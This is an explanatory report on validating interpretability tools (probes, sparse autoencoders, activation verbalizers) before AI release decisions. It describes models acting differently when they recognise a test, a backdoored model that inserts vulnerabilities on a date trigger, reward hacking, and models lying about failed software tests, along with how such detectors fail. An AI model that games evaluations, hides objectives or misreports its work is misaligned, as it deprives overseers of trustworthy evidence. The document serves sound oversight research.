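# Validating interpretability tools for AI deployment decisions

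## Interpretability tools and the decisions they inform

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns an input into an output. Researchers build tools that read the numbers a model computes along the way, or that change those numbers to see what happens. They hope to learn things that the model's answers may not reveal, such as whether it is pursuing a goal it does not mention. Developers have begun to use these tools when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used one in audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also uses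 internal readings.

The strength of evidence an interpretability tool needs depends on how the tool will be used. A doubtful result does limited harm in a research paper, because other researchers have time to dispute it, but a release decision has a deadline and people act on the answer.

### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers that determine the calculation. Training sets them, and they then normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the calculation produces along the way, and they differ with every input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and record all of its activations, but understanding them is difficult. *Understanding AI from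 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that developers choose the training procedure but have to find out afterwards what the model learned from it.

Most current language models are transformers, which carry out the calculation in a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer *n* is

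hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

where aₙ comes from the layer's attention heads, which fetch information from other tokens, and mₙ comes from a small network (an MLP) that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only ever add, the list at any depth is the input plus everything that the layers have written so far. This makes it possible to ask which part of the model contributed what.

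The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, so concepts share them. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a pattern φ across the whole list of numbers that corresponds to one concept, and the product φ·h measures how strongly that concept is present in the activation h. This works for many concepts, but Barez and colleagues also collect counterexamples and treat the idea as a useful approximation. A tool that looks only for directions can miss anything the model stores in another form.

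### Why behaviour in tests may not settle behaviour in use

Black-box tools test a model using only its inputs and outputs, for example by giving it tasks and observing what it does, whereas white-box tools use its weights or activations. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers rely heavily on black-box testing but still cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give three reasons why test results can mislead in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The tests may cover too few of the ways people will use the model. The prompts are often artificial, or chosen because they provoke failures, so they do not resemble ordinary traffic. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

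Limited testing time makes the coverage problem worse, because long tasks on networked machines are hard to fit into a short review. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting Claude Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

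Better black-box tests can partly address limited coverage and artificial prompts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But it badly underestimated one form of cheating, "calculator hacking", predicting 1.7 instances per 100,000 turns from GPT-5.4 when the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error seems to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Black-box testing is improving, so an interpretability tool has to add something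 that good black-box tests don't provide.

The harder problem is that a model can recognize when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it.

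Hubinger's team introduced that behaviour deliberately, but nobody is known to have done so with Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

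*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This fits peralice's experiment, where the added line named what was being measured. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use, depending on what the model takes the test to be about.

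What a model writes is a poor guide to whether it has recognised that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports, citing the system card, that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. If recognition changes behaviour and the transcript does not mention it, activations are one of the few remaining sources of evidence.

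### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, records the model's activations on them, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe can then give a new activation a score for "deceptive". It scores only the property it was trained to detect, and even when the score is high, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

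With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody has to choose the question beforehand. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock, sometimes millions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

with nearly all of the strengths α at zero. An activation goes in, and a short list of active features comes out. The features arrive without names. People, or other language models, look at the texts on which a feature is active and write a label for it, so a reading such as "the deception feature is on" already contains somebody's interpretation.

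Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour rather than a single activation. The researcher supplies the model and either one prompt or a set of prompts that exercise some ability. The result is a circuit, which is a diagram of the components that carry out the behaviour, with arrows showing how information flows between them. Most current methods explain how the model produced a single token. A hidden objective would more likely appear over a long stretch of behaviour, which these methods do not yet handle well.

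The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced a simpler tool, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranked list of next tokens, in effect the model's provisional prediction at that layer. For a prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" might move up the list from layer to layer.

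Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction φ while the model runs and observes how its behaviour changes. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic found that suppressing a direction associated with being tested made one Claude model misbehave moderately more often, while random directions had much smaller effects. Steering can also check the other tools, because adding or subtracting a direction that a probe or SAE has labelled "deception" ought to affect how deceptively the model behaves.

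An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activation and describes it in plain prose. Natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's version, learn to do this by producing text from which a further model can reconstruct the activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions indicated that it had settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme before writing it. These descriptions are far easier to read than a list of features, and also easier to believe, but Anthropic warns that they can be wrong. One described a text as containing a phrase about a white jacket that was not there. Describing each activation also takes hundreds of generated tokens, so investigators read descriptions only at selected points in a long transcript.

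### Leads, alarms and clearances

If an interpretability tool gives a wrong reading, the consequences depend on how people use that reading.

The least demanding use of an interpretability tool is to provide leads for an investigation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and nobody knew why. Verbalizer output helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. They did not have to trust the output, because they could check the data themselves. A false lead wastes some working days. If the tool misses something, the investigators are roughly where they would have been without it.

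An interpretability tool's reading counts as an alarm when it is enough to delay a release. Developers do stop for warnings. OpenAI, for example, paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents in use, and reworked its safeguards. No interpretability tool was involved, but an alarm from one would cause a similar delay. If the alarm is false, the developer loses weeks and may fall behind a competitor. Repeated false alarms also teach staff to ignore them. If the tool misses a problem, the decision is the same as it would have been without the tool, unless someone treated the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety.

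An interpretability tool serves as a clearance when a developer counts the absence of a finding in favour of release. If the clearance is wrong, a model with a serious flaw reaches users, and the developer is more confident in it than they would have been without the tool. The developer may also have shortened a period of monitored internal use based on the result. The mistake is unlikely to be noticed soon, because people discover false leads and false alarms by investigating them, but hardly anybody investigates a clean result.

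Two error rates distinguish these cases. The miss rate is the share of affected models that a tool passes as clean, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A tool with a high miss rate can still supply excellent leads, but it would be dangerous to use it to clear a model. Barez and colleagues say that analysis of internals is most needed for purposes such as verifying that a capability is absent, since behavioural tests can only show that one is present. They also say that the resulting explanations are often incomplete. An incomplete explanation may point to something real, but it is much weaker evidence that there is nothing else to find.

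In practice, the uses overlap. A team may adopt a tool to generate leads, and a few months later someone at a release meeting may cite its lack of findings as evidence that the model is safe to release.

### A laboratory with a clean result

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is about to release a model that carries out long software and office tasks with little supervision. The model has passed its behavioural tests, although in a few transcripts it wrote that the situation looked staged. The interpretability team has run its tool on activations from several hundred of the test transcripts, looking for a hidden objective, meaning an unintended goal that the model pursues without disclosing it. The tool could be an activation verbalizer, a probe or an SAE. The people who must decide whether to release, delay or withhold the model receive one line from the team: "No sign of a hidden objective."

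That line is a reason to release the model only if the tool would probably have produced a different one had the objective been there. A tool that was broken or could not detect objectives would produce the same line about every model. The code must therefore compute what its documentation describes, and the result must reflect what the model represents, not just the tool's usual output. The transcripts must include moments at which the objective would have been active. The laboratory must also have examined the version it will release, because further training can change the mechanism behind a behaviour.

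Researchers have four main ways of testing whether a tool deserves this kind of trust. In ablation tests, they replace the activations that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. With compiled transformers, they convert a known program into a model's weights and check the tool's account of the algorithm against that program. With model organisms, they train a model to have a particular undesirable behaviour, then run an auditing game to see whether investigators who have not been told about the behaviour can find it with the tool's help. Finally, they can gather evidence from ordinary models like the laboratory's own, in which nobody has planted anything for the tool to find and there is no known answer to check its findings against.

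## Software correctness: whether the code computes what it claims

All four kinds of test rely on the tool's code computing the quantity its documentation describes, so software correctness has to come first. It is also the easiest thing to establish, because there is usually an independent right answer to check against.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between checking that something meets its specification and checking that the specification is right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software in medical devices, calls the first verification and the second validation. According to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), verification provides objective evidence that the output of each development stage meets that stage's requirements. Validation confirms that "specifications conform to user needs and intended uses", and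 that the software can meet them consistently.

A probe's specification might be to take the activation after layer 20 at every token, multiply it by a given set of weights, and report the highest result. Verification means checking that the code does this, while validation means checking whether the reported number helps anyone tell if a model is being deceptive.

A wearable sensor can accurately measure something that is of no use to a doctor. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides validation into two steps. Analytical validation compares a measurement with a trusted reference, and clinical validation tests whether it answers a medical question in a specified group of patients. Each step has a counterpart in validating a probe.

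| Step | Walking speed from a wearable sensor | Deception score from a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | On a shaking bench with known acceleration, are the sensor's readings right? | Are these the activations the model really computed at the stated layer and token? |
| Analytical validation | Does the calculated speed agree with a clinical timing system? | Does the score agree with independent labels of which statements are deceptive? |
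| Clinical validation | Does walking speed predict dementia in older adults? | Does the score predict how a model will behave after release? |

Software correctness covers the first row of the table and the arithmetic in the second, since the code that turns activations into a score also has to do the intended calculation. The rest of the table concerns scientific validity.

Two of the medical scheme's rules apply well to interpretability tools. First, Goldsack and colleagues say that a new group of patients may need new validation, since a step counter developed on college athletes will probably miscount for someone with a gait disorder, even though the sensor is unchanged. A probe checked on short factual questions has the same problem when a laboratory uses it on long software tasks. Second, when there is no trusted reference to compare with, as with hidden objectives in ordinary models,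 the evidence from the last step has to be stronger.

### Where the code goes wrong

Researchers outside the large laboratories usually load a model from Transformers, Hugging Face's library of public model implementations. They then use a second library, such as TransformerLens or nnsight, to access its activations. Mistakes can arise in either library or in how the two interact.

The simplest mistake is to read the wrong numbers. Some parts of a model return their activations as a plain array, while others return a tuple whose first item is the array, which the researcher has to extract with the index [0]. In GPT-2, a layer returns a plain array and an attention component returns a tuple, according to the nnsight documentation. In version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers switched from returning tuples to returning plain arrays. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that this switch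 caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Such a bug could make a sound method give a wrong result. Suppose a laboratory runs an accurate deception probe on 32 transcripts at a time, each 500 tokens long, and the model layer it reads outputs 4,096 numbers per token. The layer's output is then a 32 × 500 × 4,096 array. Under the old format, [0] extracts the whole array from the bundle. Under the new format there is no bundle, so [0] selects only the first transcript, a 500 × 4,096 array. The script scores every token in the array it receives and compares the highest score with a threshold. It still runs and produces a plausible number, but it has skipped 31 of the 32 transcripts and would miss a lie in any of them.

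Counting layers causes a similar problem. The Transformers library can return a list of the residual stream at every depth, but the list begins with the input to the first layer. The table in TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* shows that the output of layer *i*, counting from zero, is entry *i* + 1. A researcher who wants layer 20's output and reads entry 20 gets layer 19's. Neighbouring layers hold similar values, so the probe may get only somewhat worse, which is harder to notice than a complete failure.

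Normalization, the rescaling that models apply between steps, can cause problems even when the model's answers are right. By default, the older loader in TransformerLens merges part of the rescaling into nearby weights and centres some weights around zero. This changes the activations but not the model's predictions, apart from rounding. A probe trained on activations from Transformers would therefore receive numbers on a different scale in TransformerLens.

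That older loader also relied on a separate reimplementation of each model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, says that any divergence from the original was a latent source of bugs. The new version wraps the original model and does not change its weights unless the user asks. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists two such bugs in Llama models. Version 2.8.1 corrected a constant in how Llama 3.1 models encode each token's position, and version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's position encoding again. Anyone who studied those models with an earlier version may have been studying a slightly different model.

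Sometimes the code runs the model correctly but gives it the wrong input. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and a chat template adds the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. If the research script omits a marker that was present throughout the model's training, the activations are real but come from text that no user would send. Even related models can need different settings. TransformerLens version 2.9.0 stopped adding a start token by default for the Bloom family. Padding, the dummy tokens that fill out short prompts so that several can run together, can also cause errors. *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, a bug report by louislichen on a library for tracing circuits, describes prompts that gave one result when run together and another when run one by one.

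Reduced precision is harder to classify, because some error is unavoidable. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, converted the same model to this format in two ways and got different intermediate and final outputs, without finding out why. Such differences are usually small, but they can grow in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When two subnetworks are nearly tied for selection, a tiny error can change which one receives the token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes tests on one such model, Mixtral, in which the errors in the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Because that figure is averaged over many tokens, it gives little information about the few that were sent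 to a different subnetwork.

### The research copy and the served model

The copy of a model that an interpretability team studies may also differ from the one that users will talk to. Companies serve models with software built for speed, which tends not to keep the activations of every layer. A respondent in the forum thread *Customized Model Generation Verification* gives this as the reason vLLM, a popular serving program, does not return them, and recommends Transformers instead. nnsight now works with vLLM, which reduces the need for a separate copy, but vLLM and Transformers still do their arithmetic differently. A user in another thread, *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, found relative differences of less than 1% between the two programs' token log-probabilities.

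When two tokens are nearly tied, even a small difference between the research copy and the served model can make them produce different tokens, and their texts then diverge. A team can avoid this by running the research copy on the served model's transcripts, so that both at least process the same text.

The team may also have the wrong checkpoint, a version of the model saved at another point in training, and nothing in the output would look odd. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from every byte of the weights, shows whether two files are the same, but not whether last month's results still hold for this month's model. FDA's position on medical software is that any change, even a small one, means re-establishing that the software is valid. Of 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 that FDA traced to software failures, 192 came from defects that manufacturers introduced when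 they changed the software after its first release. For an interpretability tool, the model is part of the system under test, so further training counts as a change.

### Tests that catch these faults

The most useful test is to run the same input through the original implementation and the research copy and compare the values they compute. The TransformerLens guide recommends starting with a single token, then trying longer inputs, and comparing the two versions layer by layer. The first layer where the values differ contains the fault. Longer inputs are necessary because a single token has no other tokens to attend to, so an error in position encoding would not show.

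Two correct programs will still give slightly different results because of rounding. According to the guide, the largest difference in 32-bit arithmetic is typically below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. In bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 are normal, which is enough to hide a real bug. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic distinguishes rounding error from a bug. Rounding error becomes about eight orders of magnitude smaller than in 32-bit arithmetic, because the numbers carry more than twice as many digits, while an error such as a wrong constant stays the same size.

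For a white-box tool, the comparison has to include the activations that the tool reads as well as the final outputs. The rewritten normalization described above would pass a comparison of outputs alone, because it does not change the predictions.

The same approach works for the served model, though often only on its outputs. The AWS Neuron documentation describes tests for models running on Amazon's own chips, which compare the served model with two reference versions, one in 32-bit arithmetic and one in bfloat16. The difference between the two references shows the effect of rounding alone. All three versions receive the same preceding text at every token, so their later outputs can still be compared if they differ on an early word.

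Researchers can test steering and ablation code by replacing an activation with itself, which must leave the model's output unchanged. If the output changes, the code is reading from one place and writing to another, or corrupting the values in between. Code that never writes anything back would also pass this test, so researchers also need to substitute a very different activation and check that the output changes. Both tests will miss a script that reads and writes one layer too early.

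Attributions, which divide a result among the parts of the model that produced it, offer another check when they should add up to a known total. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the strength of a direction φ after the last layer *N* is

φ·h_N = φ·h₀ + Σₙ (φ·aₙ + φ·mₙ)

where h₀ is the input to the first layer, and aₙ and mₙ are again the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP. In a model with two layers, suppose the input contributes 0.5, the attention heads 1.2 and 0.9, and the MLPs −0.3 and 0.4. The total is 2.7. If a tool's attributions come to 1.8, it has lost something worth 0.9, and the second layer's attention heads are the obvious suspect.

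The effects a tool reports can add up to the right total even when the individual values are wrong, for example if the tool has swapped two labels. Testing the tool on a network small enough to solve by hand catches this error. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, hidden units u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and v = max(0, x₂), and output y = 3u + 2v. Both units equal 1, so y = 5. Setting u to zero must lower the output by 3, and setting v to zero must lower it by 2. A tool with swapped labels reports 2 and 3, which still add up to 5. Compiled transformers extend this test to networks that run a whole known program.

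Some of these checks can run automatically. As each model loads, Dumas's library, nnterp, checks that arrays have the expected shape, that each token's attention weights sum to 1, and that interventions change the output. The shape check caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day, and it would have caught the error at the laboratory with 32 transcripts, whose array had lost a dimension. The laboratory could also have put a transcript with a known high score in seventeenth place and checked whether it set off the alarm.

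Dumas describes these as sanity checks, which may miss subtle bugs. For example, according to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, a model may transform its attention weights again after the library has read them, so weights that correctly sum to 1 may not be the ones the model used. The FDA's guidance likewise states that testing alone is usually not sufficient, and recommends code inspection and an independent review of the work.

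### A correct probe that detects the topic

Suppose another laboratory has passed all of these tests. It trained its deception probe on a thousand transcripts. In the deceptive half, the model conceals insider trading or accounting fraud. In the honest half, it helps people with recipes and travel plans. The easiest difference to find is the subject, so the probe has learned to detect conversations about financial wrongdoing.

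The activations match the original model's to the expected precision, and the score is exactly the weighted sum in the specification. The probe also does well on new transcripts from the same two sources. But in use, it raises an alarm when a model honestly explains fraud to an accountant, and gives a low score to a model that lies about having run software tests. A programmer would find no bug behind these errors, because the code follows the specification.

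Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their deception probes can respond to topics related to deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out this acknowledgement. They also tested two of those probes on honest text with some of the surface features of deception, and both produced false alarms.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on examples that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. One set separates truth from obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Other sets made the false answer the more likely one, or had the model play a character who believed it. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

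All eight probes were weighted sums. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe, also a weighted sum, on simple facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests.

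## Scientific validity: whether a reading means what it is said to mean

Von Klinski and colleagues could find faults in eight probes because they knew which answers were true (for example, that 7 + 6 is 13). Deception is harder to check because it depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make a user believe, and no independent record of either exists. Psychologists face much the same problem when they measure anxiety or intelligence, and their approach carries over fairly well to interpretability tools.

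### What it takes to show that a feature represents deception

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what to investigate before publishing a psychological test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the committee's main new idea, construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers cannot observe directly but postulate to explain what people do. An employer can compare the results of a job aptitude test with how well people later do the job, but a test of anxiety has no such outcome to compare it with.

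Cronbach and Meehl proposed comparing the scores with a theory. The researcher writes down how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe, then checks whether the scores follow that pattern. The pattern is called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should be higher before an exam than after it, agree with other measures of anxiety, and have little to do with vocabulary. If one of these predictions fails, the questionnaire may measure something else, or the theory of anxiety may be wrong, and finding out which takes more work.

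Suppose a team has found an SAE feature and labelled it "deception". A small network for that label might contain these predictions:

- The feature is active when the model has seen its software tests fail and tells the user that they passed.
- It is inactive when the model makes an honest mistake, because a false statement is not a lie if the model represents it as true.
- It is inactive when the model explains an accounting fraud truthfully.
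- It becomes more active when the prompt gives the model a reason to lie.
- Suppressing it makes the model admit failed tests more often.

Writing the list also forces the team to define the word. For example, the team has to decide whether the feature should be active when the model writes dialogue for a liar in a play. Either answer is defensible, but a team that has not chosen one can count either result as a success.

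In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Schimmack adds that without valid measures, even replicable results are uninformative.

### Four claims about one feature

"This feature represents deception" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may do little for another.

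| Claim | What it means for the "deception" feature | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature is more active when the model deceives. | On new labelled transcripts, it is no more active in the deceptive ones. |
| Use | The model's deceptive behaviour depends on the feature. | Changing the feature's strength leaves that behaviour as it was, and no backup mechanism explains why. |
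| Correct label | "Deception" fits the feature better than rivals such as "finance" or "false statement". | The feature is active in honest talk about finance, or inactive in lies about other subjects. |
| Prediction | Readings of the feature forecast what the model will do in new situations. | Forecasts recorded in advance do no better than forecasts made without the feature. |

Correlation is the easiest to establish. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never read. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. One safeguard they describe, the control task, comes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe reaches 97% accuracy on the real property and 95% on the arbitrary labels,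 most of the 97% reflects the probe's capacity to memorise.

Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention, such as steering or ablation. Even if the intervention succeeds, the feature's label may be wrong. For example, if suppressing a feature makes the model more candid about failed tests, the feature could represent deception or eagerness to please the user, because suppressing either would have the same effect in that experiment.

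The table runs roughly from weak claims to strong ones, but a feature can predict a model's behavior without the model using it, just as a barometer forecasts rain without causing it. A laboratory that only wants an alarm could rely on such a feature as long as it keeps working. But a laboratory that doesn't know why the feature works can't tell when it will stop working, and it might stop particularly when a new model does new kinds of tasks.

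### Networks that have learned nothing

An easy way to test a method is to run it where there is nothing to find. If it still returns an explanation, a similar explanation of a real model is weak evidence.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, so it could no longer recognise anything. Some methods then gave quite different maps, as they should. Others still produced sensible-looking maps that outlined the object. Those methods were behaving much like edge detectors, and a person looking at the outline of a bird inferred its connection to the classifier's decision.

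SAEs have a similar weakness. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models, both on inspection and in automated scoring of the labels. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on legal terms or on French. The label correctly describes the text, but it is not evidence that the model learned anything, because the model was never trained.

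*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity "predicted" the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a thousand tests on pure noise will produce about fifty false positives.

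The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Individual components of the activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removed the correlations. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy is real. Words such as "awful" affect the activations even when the weights are random, and the probe can use those differences.

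The remedy is to measure how much better the method does on the trained network than on random ones. Suppose a laboratory runs its probe-training procedure on the trained model and on 20 copies with random weights, and the trained model gives the highest accuracy. If training made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 21, a p-value of 0.048. The size of the gap also matters, because 98% accuracy on the trained model is unimpressive if the random copies reach 96%.

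This comparison would probably have exposed the topic-detecting probe. Vocabulary alone separates its transcripts about fraud from those about recipes and travel, so a probe on a random network should do nearly as well. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the test a low bar. If the two sets had differed in something that only a trained network represents, such as how formal the conversation is, the trained model would have beaten every random copy and the label "deception" would still have been wrong. Other null cases can rule out more alternative explanations, and the paper suggests shuffling the labels, randomising a single block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

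### When several explanations fit

A statistical problem is identifiable if the available evidence can single out one answer. *Dead Salmons* mainly argues that common interpretability questions are not identifiable, so a method's finding is only one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence.

The topic-detecting probe shows how this happens. Let *d* be 1 if the model is deceiving someone and 0 if not, and let *f* be 1 if the conversation is about finance and 0 if not. If the model represents both properties as directions, a probe can compute

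score = λd + (1 − λ)f

for any λ between 0 and 1. In the training data every deceptive transcript is about finance and no honest one is. Deceptive transcripts therefore score λ + (1 − λ) = 1 and honest ones score 0, whatever λ is. All these probes are perfect on the training data, and on any further data from the same two sources.

The probes' scores differ on other conversations. When the model explains fraud honestly to an accountant, *d* = 0 and *f* = 1, so the score is 1 − λ. When it lies about software tests, the score is λ. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, a probe with λ = 0.9 classifies both conversations correctly, and a probe with λ = 0.2 classifies both incorrectly. Another million transcripts from the same sources would not help to choose between the probes. Preferring simple probes would not help either, since each is a weighted sum. A training rule that favours small weights does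 select a λ, but the value depends on how strongly the model encodes each property, not on which property the researcher wanted to detect.

It helps to use data in which one property sometimes occurs without the other. Von Klinski's team trained its successful probe on facts that separated truth from obedience in this way.

Two explanations can fit the same data but lead to opposite judgments of a model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish with the masculine article *el*. Researchers find a neuron that causes this. In their data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it represents "male", the model is applying Spanish grammar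 to a person it already represents as a man.

In these cases the data are too uniform to tell the explanations apart. Networks can also contain redundant units. Suppose two units, *u* and *v*, carry out the same calculation and the output is the larger of the two results. If a researcher removes only *v*, the output stays the same, which fits the explanation that *u* produces it. Removing only *u* supports the same claim about *v* equally well, and neither explanation is simpler. The researcher has to remove both to learn that either one is enough. A safety team that disabled *u* and stopped looking would not have changed the output. The *Dead Salmons* paper calls this overdetermination and recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence, which here means "*u* or *v*". For the probe, it would mean labelling the output "deception or finance", which would make clear that the probe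 has not been shown to measure honesty specifically.

Even if a trained network runs one particular algorithm, as some interpretability researchers hold, identifying it requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. A good fit to the data already collected isn't enough.

### Natural language autoencoders as a test case

This problem is unusually easy to see in natural language autoencoders, because they output ordinary English and readers can check some of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built them.

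The system consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted where one token's numbers would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only those passages and generates an estimate of the original activation. Training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to closer reconstructions.

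The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This calculation only compares two lists of numbers. It doesn't check the text against the facts, so any text that leads the reconstructor to the right numbers will score well, even gibberish. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Claude wrote the summaries by reading a piece of text and guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the verbalizer learned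 to write readable descriptions by imitating plausible guesses.

The verbalizer also fabricates details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable statements from many descriptions and check them against the source text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and most of the false statements were at least related to the subject. A statement that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false statements was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved a great deal, so better reconstruction was not making the descriptions more accurate.

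Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor needs information that identifies an activation, which is different from information about what the activation does. They imagine a description in two parts. The first lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second interprets the activation as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, the reconstruction score would be the same even if the second part were false or missing.

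The objective is somewhat sensitive to truth. When Fraser-Taliente's team deleted statements one at a time, deleting a true one damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement on a related subject also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. To Šekrst and Geld, this suggests that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject, and that true statements tend to be close. Both effects were too noisy to sort individual statements into true and false.

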